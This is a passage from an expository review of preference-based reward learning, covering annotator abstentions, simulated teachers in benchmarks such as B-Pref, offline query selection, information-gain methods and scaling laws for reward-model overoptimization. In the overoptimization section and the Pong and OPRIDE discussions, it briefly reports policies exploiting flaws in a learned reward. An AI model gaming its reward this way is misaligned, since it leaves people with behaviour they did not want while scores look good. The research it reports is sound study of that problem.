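Unlike "equal", the answer "cannot say" may have nothing to do with the rewards. Suppose an annotator skips the 30% of pairs that are in a language they can't read. A skip is then equally likely under every plausible reward function, so it gives the learner no information about the rewards, just like an answer about two identical clips.

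Abstentions are informative about the reward if their frequency depends on it and the learner models that dependence. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) applies this idea to qualities that judges leave unmentioned. Four AI judges picked the better of two student essays and listed the qualities on which the winner was ahead. In the paper's model, a judge is more likely to mention a quality the further ahead the winner is on it, so an omission is evidence of a small or negative difference. On held-out comparisons, this model predicted mentions better than one that gave each quality a fixed chance of a mention, reducing a standard measure of error by 3% to 23%, so the omissions carried some information, though in some cases very little. Researchers could similarly test annotators' abstentions by checking whether the estimated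 reward gap helps predict which comparisons each annotator skips.

Dropping abstentions is safe for a single pair if annotators are equally likely to abstain whichever item they prefer. Otherwise the remaining answers give the wrong proportions. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one. If 6 of those 60 and 20 of the other 40 abstain, the learner receives 54 votes for the blunt answer and 20 for the tactful one. Apparent support for the blunt answer rises from 60% to 73%, and the learned reward gap rises from 0.41 to 0.99.

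Bias can also arise when abstention depends only on the items. Suppose people prefer longer answers to technical questions and shorter answers to casual ones, with true weights on length of +1 and −1. Half of the pairs are technical, and the answers in every pair differ in length by one unit. If annotators answered everything, a reward model with a single weight for length would learn a weight of 0. If they skip 60% of the technical pairs and 10% of the casual ones, it learns −0.36 and penalizes long technical answers, although people prefer them. A reward model with a separate weight for each topic would avoid this bias, but its technical weight would be less precise because it would have fewer technical labels than planned.

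Test sets have the same problem. In the threshold model, at a gap of 2, a perfect reward model agrees with 94% of the annotator's answers when the annotator can abstain and 88% when the annotator must choose. Accuracy on answered pairs therefore overstates accuracy on all pairs.

### Abstaining compared with guessing

An annotator who doesn't know the answer can abstain or guess. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) compares the two in threshold classification. In the simplest case, every item is a number between 0 and 1, and its true label is 1 if it lies above an unknown threshold and 0 otherwise. The learner can ask about any item any number of times, and the labeler answers 0 or 1, or abstains. The aim is to locate the threshold to within ε using few queries.

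Suppose that a labeler knows the answer with probability Δ^γ for an item at distance Δ from the threshold, so items near the threshold are the hardest. When it doesn't know, it either always abstains or always flips a coin. Yan and colleagues show that, ignoring logarithmic factors, locating the threshold to within ε takes on the order of ε^(−γ) queries if the labeler abstains and ε^(−2γ) if it guesses. With γ = 1, locating the threshold ten times as precisely takes about 10 times as many queries with abstentions and 100 times as many with guesses.

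The reason is that the learner can tell when the labeler abstains but not when it guesses. Yan and colleagues write that a noisy label might mislead the learner "but an abstention response never does". Suppose that, for a given point, the labeler knows the answer 1% of the time. If it otherwise abstains, the learner needs about 100 queries on average to get a label, which is certainly right. If it otherwise guesses, 50.5% of the labels are right, and the learner needs about 40,000 queries before the excess over 50% reaches two standard errors.

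Their algorithm also learns from how often the labeler abstains. It keeps an interval that should contain the threshold and asks repeatedly about the points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through it. If the labeler answers significantly more often at the first point than at the middle one, the threshold must be nearer the middle, so the algorithm cuts off the lowest quarter. It makes the same cut if the labeler gives significantly more 0s than 1s at the first point, and it uses corresponding tests to cut off the highest quarter. It doesn't need to know the abstention or error rates in advance.

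If the abstention rate rises steeply enough as queries approach the threshold, the learner can find the threshold from that rate alone, even if up to half of the labels are wrong. A flat rate doesn't help. Yan and colleagues give the example of a labeler who abstains 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. To find where in that range the threshold lies, the learner has to rely on the noisy labels.

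The claim that abstentions never mislead also depends on the assumption that they don't become rarer closer to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is at 0.7 but the labeler abstains most around 0.3, where the items are unfamiliar. The algorithm could infer from the abstentions that the threshold is near 0.3 and cut off the part of the interval that contains the true threshold.

### What reward learning would require

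This result is about classification and doesn't transfer directly to reward models. The closest case is the household robot from the previous section, which has to learn its user's ideal speed. If it offers two speeds, the user prefers the faster one when the ideal is above their midpoint. The ideal is therefore a threshold: as the midpoint rises past it, the user's preference switches from the faster speed to the slower one.

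"Equal" answers would give the faster rate there only if the user gave them almost every time the midpoint is close to the ideal. In the threshold model with δ = 1, the user still picks a speed 54% of the time when the two are equally good, and those picks are random. The number of queries therefore grows as ε^(−2), the usual square-root rate. Near the ideal, the option to answer "equal" raises the information per query from 0.25 to 0.29, which reduces the number of queries only by a constant factor, a saving of about 13%.

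Most rewards depend on many features. Yan and colleagues extend their algorithm to a smooth boundary in d dimensions, but the number of queries grows by a further factor of ε^(−(d − 1)/s), where s measures the smoothness. With ten dimensions, s = 2 and ε = 0.1, that factor is about 30,000. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the boundary between preferring A and preferring B is flat. The bound doesn't account for this flatness, and a method specialized to it should need far fewer queries.

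The learner would also have to construct any pair it wants and get independent answers to repeated questions. A robot simulator can produce almost any pair, but a language model can't easily write two answers with exactly the required differences. A person who sees the same pair twice may also remember their first answer. A classifier only has to find where preferences switch, while a reward model also has to capture how large the differences in reward are. Finally, annotators would have to abstain because two items are close in reward, not because they lack the knowledge to judge them.

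### When every abstention uses up a query

*Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2019) studies a setting closer to ordinary data collection. The learner has a fixed pool of items and a fixed number of queries. An abstention counts as a query, and asking again about the same item doesn't help, because the labeler would abstain again.

The learner fits one model of the labels and another of the chance r that the labeler abstains on each item. An abstention updates only the second model, because the method assumes that the two are independent. It therefore reveals nothing about the labels, but it helps the learner avoid items that the labeler is unlikely to label. One version of the method picks the item with the highest value of

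1 − r² − (1 − r)² × (sum of the squared label probabilities).

An item with two equally likely labels scores 0.50 if the labeler never abstains, peaks at 0.67 when the chance of abstention is one third, and falls to zero when the labeler always abstains. An item with a two-thirds chance of abstention scores the same as one that is certain to get a label. Under this rule, learning about the labeler counts as a benefit in itself, even if the researcher cares only about labels. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the rule achieves at least 63% of the best possible value, but that value also includes information about abstentions.

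They tested their methods on classifying newsgroup posts by topic, with simulated abstentions, and compared them with random selection and an ordinary acquisition rule. They measured performance by the area under the accuracy curve over 300 queries, averaged over ten runs. Modelling abstentions helped consistently once the labeler abstained on more than 40% of the pool, if the abstentions were on posts unrelated to either topic, and it helped above 50% if they were on easy posts.

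The results were weakest when the labeler abstained on hard posts, those closest to the boundary between topics. In that case, the methods beat both baselines only when abstentions made up 20–40% of the pool. At other rates, neither they nor the ordinary rule did much better than random selection. Abstention on hard items is probably the most relevant case for preferences, since acquisition rules tend to pick uncertain items and people often decline to judge them. It also violates the independence assumption, because an abstention is then evidence that the post lies near the boundary. Yan and colleagues' algorithm would use that evidence, but this method does not.

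Knowing when the annotator tends to abstain made a large difference. With a good estimate of who would abstain on what, based on abstentions across the whole training set, the paper's methods did better than all the others, even on hard posts. A real project would have to get such an estimate from the annotator's earlier work.

### Decisions under uncertainty

Hard decisions can also reveal the most about what people value. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies a learner that watches someone decide and asks no questions. In its main example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor's preferences reduce to one number, c, which is the loss from treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack. The loss from failing to treat a patient who is having one is 1 − c. The best decision is to treat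 whenever the chance of a heart attack is at least c.

If the diagnosis is always certain, every doctor treats the patients who are having heart attacks and nobody else, so c could be anything between 0 and 1. If a doctor treats a patient with a 25% chance but not one with a 15% chance, c must lie between 0.15 and 0.25. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the learner can estimate c to within ε, with 95% confidence, from

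ln(40) / (pε)

decisions, where p measures how common patients with a risk close to c are. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p is 1 and about 74 decisions are enough for an error of at most 0.05. If only a tenth as many patients are close to c, the learner needs about 740. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, and if there is no uncertainty, no number of decisions is enough.

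The result holds even for a doctor who ignores some of the available evidence, as long as the learner knows which evidence the doctor uses and some technical conditions are met. If the learner must also work out which evidence the doctor uses, the number of decisions needed grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. In all cases, the learner must know the true risk for each patient, and the doctor must weigh expected costs consistently, which people often don't do.

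The doctor here is unsure of the facts but has fixed preferences. An annotator may instead be unsure of their own preferences, and then a forced decision reveals less. Still, the result shows what a learner can lose by dropping hard cases. Suppose the doctor's c is 0.2, and the doctor answers "cannot say" for every patient with a risk between 15% and 25%. If the learner drops those cases, it can't narrow c down further than that range, however many other patients it sees. If it knows that the doctor's abstentions are centred on c, it can estimate c as the midpoint, 0.2.

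## Experiments with simulated teachers in control tasks

Testing acquisition rules takes more answers than most researchers can collect from people, so many experiments use a simulated teacher. Video games and simulated robots come with a reward function, such as the game score or the robot's forward speed. Researchers hide this function from the learner but give it to the simulated teacher, which adds up the true reward in each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. After training, researchers use the same function to score the policy exactly.

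A simulated teacher answers instantly, so experiments are easy to repeat. The main comparison in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* covers five kinds of reward model, each with active and random queries, on 12 tasks with 12 runs per task and 60 queries per run. That adds up to about 86,000 answers, which would take a person 96 hours at four seconds each.

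The learner must have no source of information about the reward except the teacher's preferences. Christiano and colleagues therefore blacked out the score in the video games. They also kept robot episodes running after the robot fell over, because the learner could have learned from an early end that falling is bad.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks with 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from a simulated teacher, and with 700 from people. With 700 labels, the policies came close to those trained on the true reward in every task. With 1,400 simulated labels, they did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned model rewarded behaviour that usually leads to high reward later, which makes a task easier to learn.

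Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated labels to equally efficient, except on the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they did significantly better. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this was more useful than the similar bonus in the true reward. The human results are less certain than the simulated ones because each comes from a single run, while the simulated results are averages of five.

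The seven Atari games were harder and took 5,500 human labels each. In most games, human labels did as well as or slightly worse than the same number of simulated labels, and they often matched runs with about 3,300 simulated labels, 40% fewer. The researchers suggest three possible reasons: people made mistakes, contractors working on the same run disagreed, and labels arrived at an uneven rate, so that too many covered similar moments of play.

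Two games did not fit this pattern. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human labels, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better with human labels than with the true reward. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely earns points, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

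Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using 700 simulated labels for the robots and 5,500 for the games. In one test, they chose queries at random instead of choosing those on which the ensemble disagreed. In some tasks, the disagreement rule did worse than random selection. They call the rule a crude approximation and say that a learner should ideally choose queries by how valuable it expects the answers to be.

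The timing of queries also mattered. When they all came at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward because it had no labels for behaviour the agent developed later. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

### B-Pref's imperfect teachers

The 2017 simulated teacher never made a mistake. For the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues wrote one that can be unhelpful in several ways. It handles each pair of clips in four steps:

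1. If both clips have a total reward below a skip threshold, it gives no answer.
2. Otherwise, if the totals differ by less than an equality threshold, it answers "equal".
3. Otherwise, it picks a clip with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, after multiplying the reward gap by a constant β. With a very large β, it always picks the better clip.
4. It reverses its pick with probability ε.

The benchmark compares a perfect teacher with five others, each with one fault. The Skip and Equal teachers use a threshold of 10% of the current policy's average total reward over a clip of that length, so the threshold rises as the policy improves. The Mistake teacher reverses 10% of its answers, and the Stochastic teacher has β = 1. The Myopic teacher puts more weight on recent moments, so a reward at the start of a 50-step clip counts less than 1% as much as one at the end.

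The table shows how five of these teachers would answer three invented queries if the average clip earned 20 points, which makes the threshold 2.

| Total reward of A and B | Perfect | Skip | Equal | Mistake | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0.5 | A | no answer | "equal" | A, 90% of the time | A, 73% of the time |
| 15 and 14 | A | A | "equal" | A, 90% of the time | A, 73% of the time |
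| 15 and 1 | A | A | A | A, 90% of the time | A, almost always |

In Lee and colleagues' algorithm, the Skip teacher skips a pair when both clips are poor, however much they differ in other ways, and gives a verdict on two good clips that are almost equal. This conflicts with their discussion of the results, where they describe the teacher as skipping "queries with similar behaviors". The Skip results therefore provide little evidence about annotators who abstain because a choice is close.

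The tasks were to make a two-legged Walker and a four-legged Quadruped walk, and to make a robot arm press a button and sweep an object into a hole. The main learner was PEBBLE, which first explores without any reward so that its early queries show varied behaviour. Each time the reward model changes, PEBBLE rescores all its past experience. In most tasks, it did better than PrefPPO, an updated version of the 2017 method.

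Wrong answers hurt performance the most. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the Perfect, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stochastic ones. The researchers tried to protect PEBBLE from mistakes by giving the chosen clip 95% of the weight in the loss and the other clip 5%, but this helped only slightly.

On Quadruped, the Skip and Equal teachers produced better policies than the perfect teacher. One likely reason is that a perfect teacher must pick a winner even when both robots have fallen over and one has earned only slightly more reward. This small difference gets the same label as a large one, so training pushes the two scores apart. An "equal" answer trains the reward model to give both similar scores, while a skip has no effect on them.

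The Skip result is more impressive if skipped pairs counted towards the budget, as the published procedure suggests, because the Skip teacher would then have beaten the perfect teacher with fewer labels. If skipped pairs did not count, part of its advantage could come from labels on better pairs, which a real annotator would need extra time to find.

Lee and colleagues also compared acquisition rules on Quadruped, using PEBBLE with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries. The rules based on ensemble disagreement and predictive entropy did best. Coverage rules, which pick pairs that differ as much as possible from one another, did no better than random selection and took longer to run.

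With the Equal teacher and 2,000 queries, the uncertainty rules drew more ties than the others and still produced the best policies. This supports the view that ties are informative, but this teacher is an easy case for these rules. Its answers depend only on the true reward, so predictive entropy can't waste queries on noisy answers.

### Choosing queries from recorded behaviour

In these experiments the agent generates new behaviour as it learns, whereas an offline learner gets a fixed set of recordings. It queries pairs of clips from the recordings, fits a reward model, scores every recording with it and trains a policy without acting in the world. Learning offline partly avoids the problem in the Pong experiment, because the policy tends to stay close to the recorded behaviour.

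It also creates a new problem for evaluation, because a high score on some datasets is no evidence that the reward model learned anything. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that on many standard datasets a policy does well even if the reward is zero everywhere. On expert recordings of the running robot HalfCheetah, training with the true reward gave a return of 468 and training with zero rewards gave 493. The algorithm they used copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to more reward than expected. With zero rewards all the weights are equal, so it imitates the recordings, which works well if they come from an expert.

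Shin and colleagues therefore concentrated on five tasks in which uninformative rewards clearly lowered the score. A perfect simulated teacher answered the queries, and budgets ranged from about 10 labels in a small maze to about 200 for HalfCheetah. Scores in the table are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100. Each number is the mean or interquartile mean of three runs. The interquartile mean gives the middle run four times the weight of each of the others.

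| Task | Random queries, mean | Disagreement, mean | Random queries, interquartile mean | Disagreement, interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 96.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 90.6 | 91.4 |
| HalfCheetah, random recordings | 96.1 | 113.7 | 99.3 | 101.6 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 75.2 | 138.5 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | not given | not given |

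Shin and colleagues conclude that disagreement beat random selection on all five tasks, but their figures show disagreement 21 points behind on merging traffic. Its lead elsewhere depends heavily on how one averages the runs. In the medium maze, the lead falls from 15 points to less than 1, and for the kitchen robot it rises from 25 points to 63. With only three runs per method, the results suggest that disagreement often helps but can't show by how much.

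### Why the gain may peak at a middling budget

An acquisition rule needs some labels before it can work. In one test on the random HalfCheetah recordings, Shin and colleagues started with 25, 50 or 100 randomly chosen queries and then added ten per round. Choosing queries by disagreement scored higher than random selection at all three starting sizes, with the largest gap at 50 (41.6 against 34.2).

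They suggest that 25 labels are too few to train an ensemble that can estimate its own uncertainty. Their rule has each network vote for one clip in a pair and selects the pairs with the closest votes. If the seven networks in their default ensemble have learned nothing and vote at random, they will split four to three on 55% of all pairs. The rule then can't distinguish among more than half the pool, so it selects almost at random. It can even do worse than random selection, since networks trained on the same few labels may share a mistake and so agree on the pairs that would correct it.

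With 100 initial labels, random queries already produce a good reward model, so a better rule for choosing queries has little room to improve the result. If random queries lead to a score of 98 out of 100, even a perfect rule can add only two points.

The explanation is plausible but weakly supported. A ceiling would explain why random selection catches up, but not why disagreement did worse with 100 initial queries than with 50. Chance might explain that drop, as there were again only three runs. Disagreement's lead over random selection at 50 queries was also small. If the scores are raw returns, as in the paper's other sensitivity tests, the lead is about 2.5% of the gap between a random policy and one trained on the true reward.

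The best starting point also varies by task. On Quadruped, where the agent learned from scratch, the uncertainty rules in B-Pref still outperformed random selection at 2,000 queries.

### Asking about what matters to the policy

Disagreement can also fail because queries that improve the reward model overall may not improve the policy, as noted earlier. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, address this by choosing queries according to their effect on long-run value. Their method, also called OPRIDE, fits several reward models to the answers so far and trains a value function for each, which estimates the total future reward. For two such functions V₁ and V₂, the score of a pair of trajectories A and B is

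score = |[V₁(A) − V₁(B)] − [V₂(A) − V₂(B)]|.

Suppose V₁ rates A higher by 5 and V₂ rates B higher by 2. The score is 7, and the answer will count strongly against one of the two. If both rate A higher by 5, the score is 0, however much their rewards differ at particular moments.

OPRIDE also makes the final policy more cautious. At steps where the value estimates vary most, it lowers the discount factor, for example to 0.7, so that all later rewards count for only 70% as much. This makes the policy less likely to pursue a large future reward that exists only because of an error in the reward model.

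Yang and colleagues ran experiments on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and six AntMaze tasks, in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze. They allowed ten queries per task and averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | Meta-World average | AntMaze average |
|---|---|---|
| OPRIDE | 65.3 | 56.8 |
| Information Directed Reward Learning | 57.0 | 52.8 |
| Preference Transformer | 31.4 | 50.4 |
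| Disagreement, as in Shin and colleagues | 30.4 | 27.1 |

OPRIDE leads the next-best method by 8 points on Meta-World and 4 on AntMaze. (The ten Meta-World scores listed for OPRIDE actually average 67.3.) These comparisons don't separate the effect of query choice from that of the cautious discounting. A separate test on seven Meta-World tasks used the discounting throughout and changed only how queries were chosen. Scores averaged 58.1 with random queries, 56.8 with queries chosen by disagreement, and 83.5 with OPRIDE's rule, which chooses by value. About two thirds of OPRIDE's 25-point gain over random queries came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping.

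The researchers also trained policies with zero rewards, and some of these beat policies trained with learned reward models. On the object-pushing task, zero rewards scored 57.5, almost as much as OPRIDE's 59.1, while the disagreement method scored 10.6. On sweeping, zero rewards scored 29.0, OPRIDE 78.5 and disagreement 6.8. A reward model fitted to ten labels can evidently be worse than none, so OPRIDE's large lead over disagreement is partly due to how poorly the disagreement method performed.

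OPRIDE's ten-query budget also depends on its recordings. B-Pref allowed 10,000 or 20,000 queries for its Meta-World tasks, including Sweep Into, which is also one of the ten tasks used to test OPRIDE. At four seconds per answer, 10,000 queries would take 11 hours, and ten would take 40 seconds. But PEBBLE had to discover how to sweep, while OPRIDE started with recordings, about 5% of which came from a scripted controller with some random variation. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's shortfall in which one term shrinks with the square root of the number of queries and another with the square root of the number of recordings, so no number of queries can make up for poor recordings.

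DUO applies a similar idea while the policy is still learning. Feng and colleagues report that it outperformed leading earlier methods with the same total budget on simulated walking and manipulation tasks, including when the teacher was irrational. Because DUO combines several selection criteria, these overall results don't show how much relevance to the policy contributes.

### Information gain with neural reward models

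Information gain did well in simulations with simple rewards, but it requires sampling plausible reward functions, which is hard when the reward model is a neural network. A small network with 5,000 weights has a covariance matrix with 25 million entries, which describe how uncertain each weight is and how the errors in different weights are related.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* reduces the problem to estimating 200 numbers. Its method, PreferenceEKF, trains a network briefly on eight labelled pairs and records how the weights change. It then finds the 200 directions in which they changed most and assumes that moving the weights along these directions can reach the right reward function. The covariance matrix therefore has only 40,000 entries.

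After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a quantity from noisy measurements, updates the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (answer − predicted probability).

The answer is 1 or 0, and K sets how far each number moves. K is larger for directions that are still uncertain and strongly affect the prediction. The learner can then draw any number of reward functions (100 in the main experiment) and use them to calculate the information gain of each candidate query.

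Each method received the eight starting labels and 60 more queries from a pool of 150,000 pairs. The simulated teacher answered incorrectly about 5–15% of the time, depending on the task. The table compares the area under each method's learning curve, with accuracy measured by the log-likelihood of held-out answers.

| Reward model | Gain from information-gain queries over random ones | p-value | Lead of active PreferenceEKF over the active version |
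|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | – |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| Sampling of the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |

Active selection helped the ensemble most and PreferenceEKF hardly at all. These figures imply that PreferenceEKF with random queries was about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with actively selected queries, so switching to a better reward model did more than choosing better queries. A researcher who compared active PreferenceEKF only with a randomly queried ensemble would have found a lead of about 0.17 and might have credited it to active learning.

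Part of the ensemble's disadvantage comes from its small size. In a smaller test with three runs, an ensemble of five networks gave the held-out answers a typical probability of 60%, and one of 100 networks gave them 73%. PreferenceEKF gave them 80% with only five samples. A full run of PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes with chosen queries and 10 with random ones, so selection added about two seconds per query. Sampling the last layer was about as accurate but took 13 hours.

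The rule mattered too. When disagreement or predictive entropy replaced information gain, active PreferenceEKF did no better than its random version.

These differences largely disappeared when the reward models were used to train policies. All the active methods led to similar returns, equal to or slightly below those from the true reward. This may be partly because several of the datasets come from the same collection in which Shin and colleagues found that zero rewards often work well.

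### What a simulated teacher leaves out

Simulated mistakes follow a simpler pattern than human ones. B-Pref's Mistake teacher is wrong 10% of the time whether a pair is obvious or almost tied. People are less consistent when their preference is slight, as the retest study in the first section found. An acquisition rule that selects close pairs would therefore get less reliable answers from people, but not from the Mistake teacher. The Stochastic teacher is more realistic in this respect, but its errors follow the same Bradley–Terry formula that the learner assumes.

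A simulated teacher also has access to the reward in every clip, however confusing the clip looks, so none of B-Pref's teachers abstains for lack of information. A person may press "can't tell" when the pendulum has moved off the screen, but the program can still read its angle and answer. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large motor forces from their robot tasks because people can't see forces in a video.

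Simulations also don't measure the annotator's time. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while just to understand what was happening in very short clips. Longer clips were more useful per query but less useful per frame, so the best length depends on how fast people watch and judge. A simulated teacher takes no longer to judge a hard pair than an easy one, so a reduction in queries in simulation doesn't show that a person would finish sooner.

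Finally, simulated teachers can't be used for tasks that lack a reward function, which are the tasks where people are most useful. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 human queries in less than an hour, but could judge the result only by watching it. Shin and colleagues had six people teach an agent to circle a maze and, in another task, to reach a goal. All six taught it to circle the maze, and selecting queries by disagreement gave the best results in the goal task. But each participant had first labelled 100 random pairs, and the algorithm selected its queries from those, so active selection saved them no work.

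## Experiments on training language-model reward models with fewer labels

Researchers who want a simulated teacher for a chatbot use a gold reward model, because a chatbot has no game score that could act as the true reward. The gold model labels the training pairs for smaller reward models and then scores the responses those models select.

### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this design to find out what happens when selection for a learned reward gets stronger. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the learned reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. They call this overoptimization. For best-of-N selection, the gold reward followed

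gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the divergence K = log N − (N − 1)/N, the second section's measure of how far selection moves the output. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when N is about 1,400 and falls to 1.16 when N is 60,000.

α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, but Gao and colleagues found no equally clean law for the number of labels. More labels led to higher gold reward and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same labels four times instead of once made no difference, whereas using four times as many labels helped substantially.

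With human labels, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted a rough formula for accuracy. For a reward model with 100 billion parameters and D comparisons, it reduces to

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.015 log(D / 80,000).

If the formula uses the natural logarithm, cutting the labels from 80,000 to 8,000 lowers accuracy from 72% to about 68.5%. The formula applies to helpfulness data, and results on another dataset looked quite different.

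### How much M comparisons can improve the output

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, proposes the missing law for data size. In their theoretical model, every possible response has its own reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses would be suitable answers to any given prompt. If a policy learns from M comparisons and its divergence from the original policy is at most K, then

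gain in average reward ≤ σ√(2 min[K, log(1 + 2pM)]).

Without the constants, this is √min(log M, K). Whichever is smaller, log M or K, sets the limit.

The labels limit the policy because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The rewards are independent, so the labels give no information about any other response, and choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The policy can at best choose the best suitable response among those compared, and at most about 2pM of those are suitable. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly with their number, from about 2.5σ above average for 100 draws to 3.2σ for 1,000 and 3.9σ for 10,000.

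The limit from K applies even if the policy is based on the exact reward of every response. A policy that doesn't depend on rewards gains nothing on average, and one that stays close to it can't pick rare, excellent responses very often. For example, best-of-100 selection has a divergence of 3.6, which limits its gain to 2.7σ. With exact rewards, it actually gains 2.5σ.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come close to the limit by choosing about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, it can rank 774 responses. If the labels are noisy, it ranks the responses by their share of wins. The gain then depends on log √M, which is half of log M, so for large M and K the gain falls short of the limit by a factor of at most about √2.

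### Testing the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

A language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots. The researchers split the responses to each prompt into 300 pairs. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, which a gold model with 70 billion parameters had labelled. They then applied best-of-N selection to 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward that each reward model achieved at any N.

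They fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M) to ten reward models per setting. The table gives R², the share of the variation in gold reward that each curve explains. "Tilting" gives more weight to responses with a higher learned reward instead of picking only the top one. Tilting approximates the ideal result of training with a penalty on drift.

| Setting | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
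| 0.6 billion, exact labels, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, exact labels, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

For the noisy runs, the researchers sampled each label using the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. Growth was still roughly logarithmic, but the fit was slightly looser.

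The results clearly favour slow growth over growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence for √log M over log M. With exact labels, √log M fitted better in statistical tests for the two larger models. The tests couldn't separate the two curves for the smallest model, and log M fitted that model's noisy runs slightly better. All four curves rise without limit, so the comparison doesn't test whether the gain eventually levels off.

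### The effect of using 100 times fewer labels

If the gain is proportional to √log M, reducing the labels from 300,000 to 3,000 keeps

√(log 3,000 / log 300,000) = √(8.0 / 12.6) ≈ 80%

of it. But the fitted curves also have an intercept, a, and the share kept depends heavily on its value. The table uses invented intercepts and b = 1.

| Intercept | Gain with 300,000 labels | Gain with 3,000 labels | Share kept |
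|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.55 | 2.83 | 80% |
| −1 | 2.55 | 1.83 | 72% |
| −2 | 1.55 | 0.83 | 54% |
| −2.53 | 1.02 | 0.30 | 29% |

In the last row, a reward model with 600 labels has no gain. All four rows would have the same R², since adding a constant to every gain doesn't change how well the curve fits. The 80% therefore follows from the bare law and was not measured.

The theory also allows a steeper loss, because the limit depends on pM, the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt. If 1% of comparisons are relevant (p = 1%), using 100 times fewer labels lowers the limit by 31% instead of about 20%.

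The batch size also put the smallest runs at a disadvantage. Each update of the reward model used 600 comparisons, and training made only one pass through the data, so the model with 600 labels received a single update, and one with 3,000 labels would receive five. A researcher with so few labels would probably use smaller batches and might get a better reward model.

In practice, optimization should be weaker when there are fewer labels. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM). Because K is close to log N − 1, this means changing N in proportion to M. Their construction for approaching the limit suggests changing N in proportion to √M instead. Someone who used best-of-1,000 with 300,000 labels might therefore drop to between best-of-10 and best-of-100 with 3,000. The equivalent when training a policy is to stop earlier or penalize drift more.

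These numbers are only a starting point, because the right N depends on the reward model. The researchers found the best N by checking the gold reward on the test prompts. A real project has no gold reward, so it would need to use some of its labels to choose N.

### Label count and prompt variety

The experiment added labels by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. The smallest dataset therefore covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. A dataset of 3,000 labels would cover only ten. Some of the benefit credited to more labels may come from more varied prompts.

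Most preference datasets spread their labels over many more prompts. For example, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used 200,000 prompts with one comparison each. It is unclear whether, with few labels, 3,000 comparisons on 3,000 prompts would beat 3,000 comparisons on ten.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) trained reward models on up to 11,000 maths questions and compared adding questions with adding solutions per question. For example, one eighth of the questions with 40 solutions each gives the same amount of data as all the questions with five solutions each. For a training set of a given size, using more questions with fewer solutions each consistently gave better best-of-N results, and the advantage grew with the number of responses to choose from.

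*Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) found the opposite. With the same amount of annotation, ranking more responses per prompt helped more than adding prompts. However, it trained language models directly on the rankings, without a reward model. A language model can learn from a ranking just by imitating the top response, which tends to be better when there are more candidates. The maths study is the closer match, so Aouad and colleagues' results may underestimate what a few thousand well-spread labels can do.

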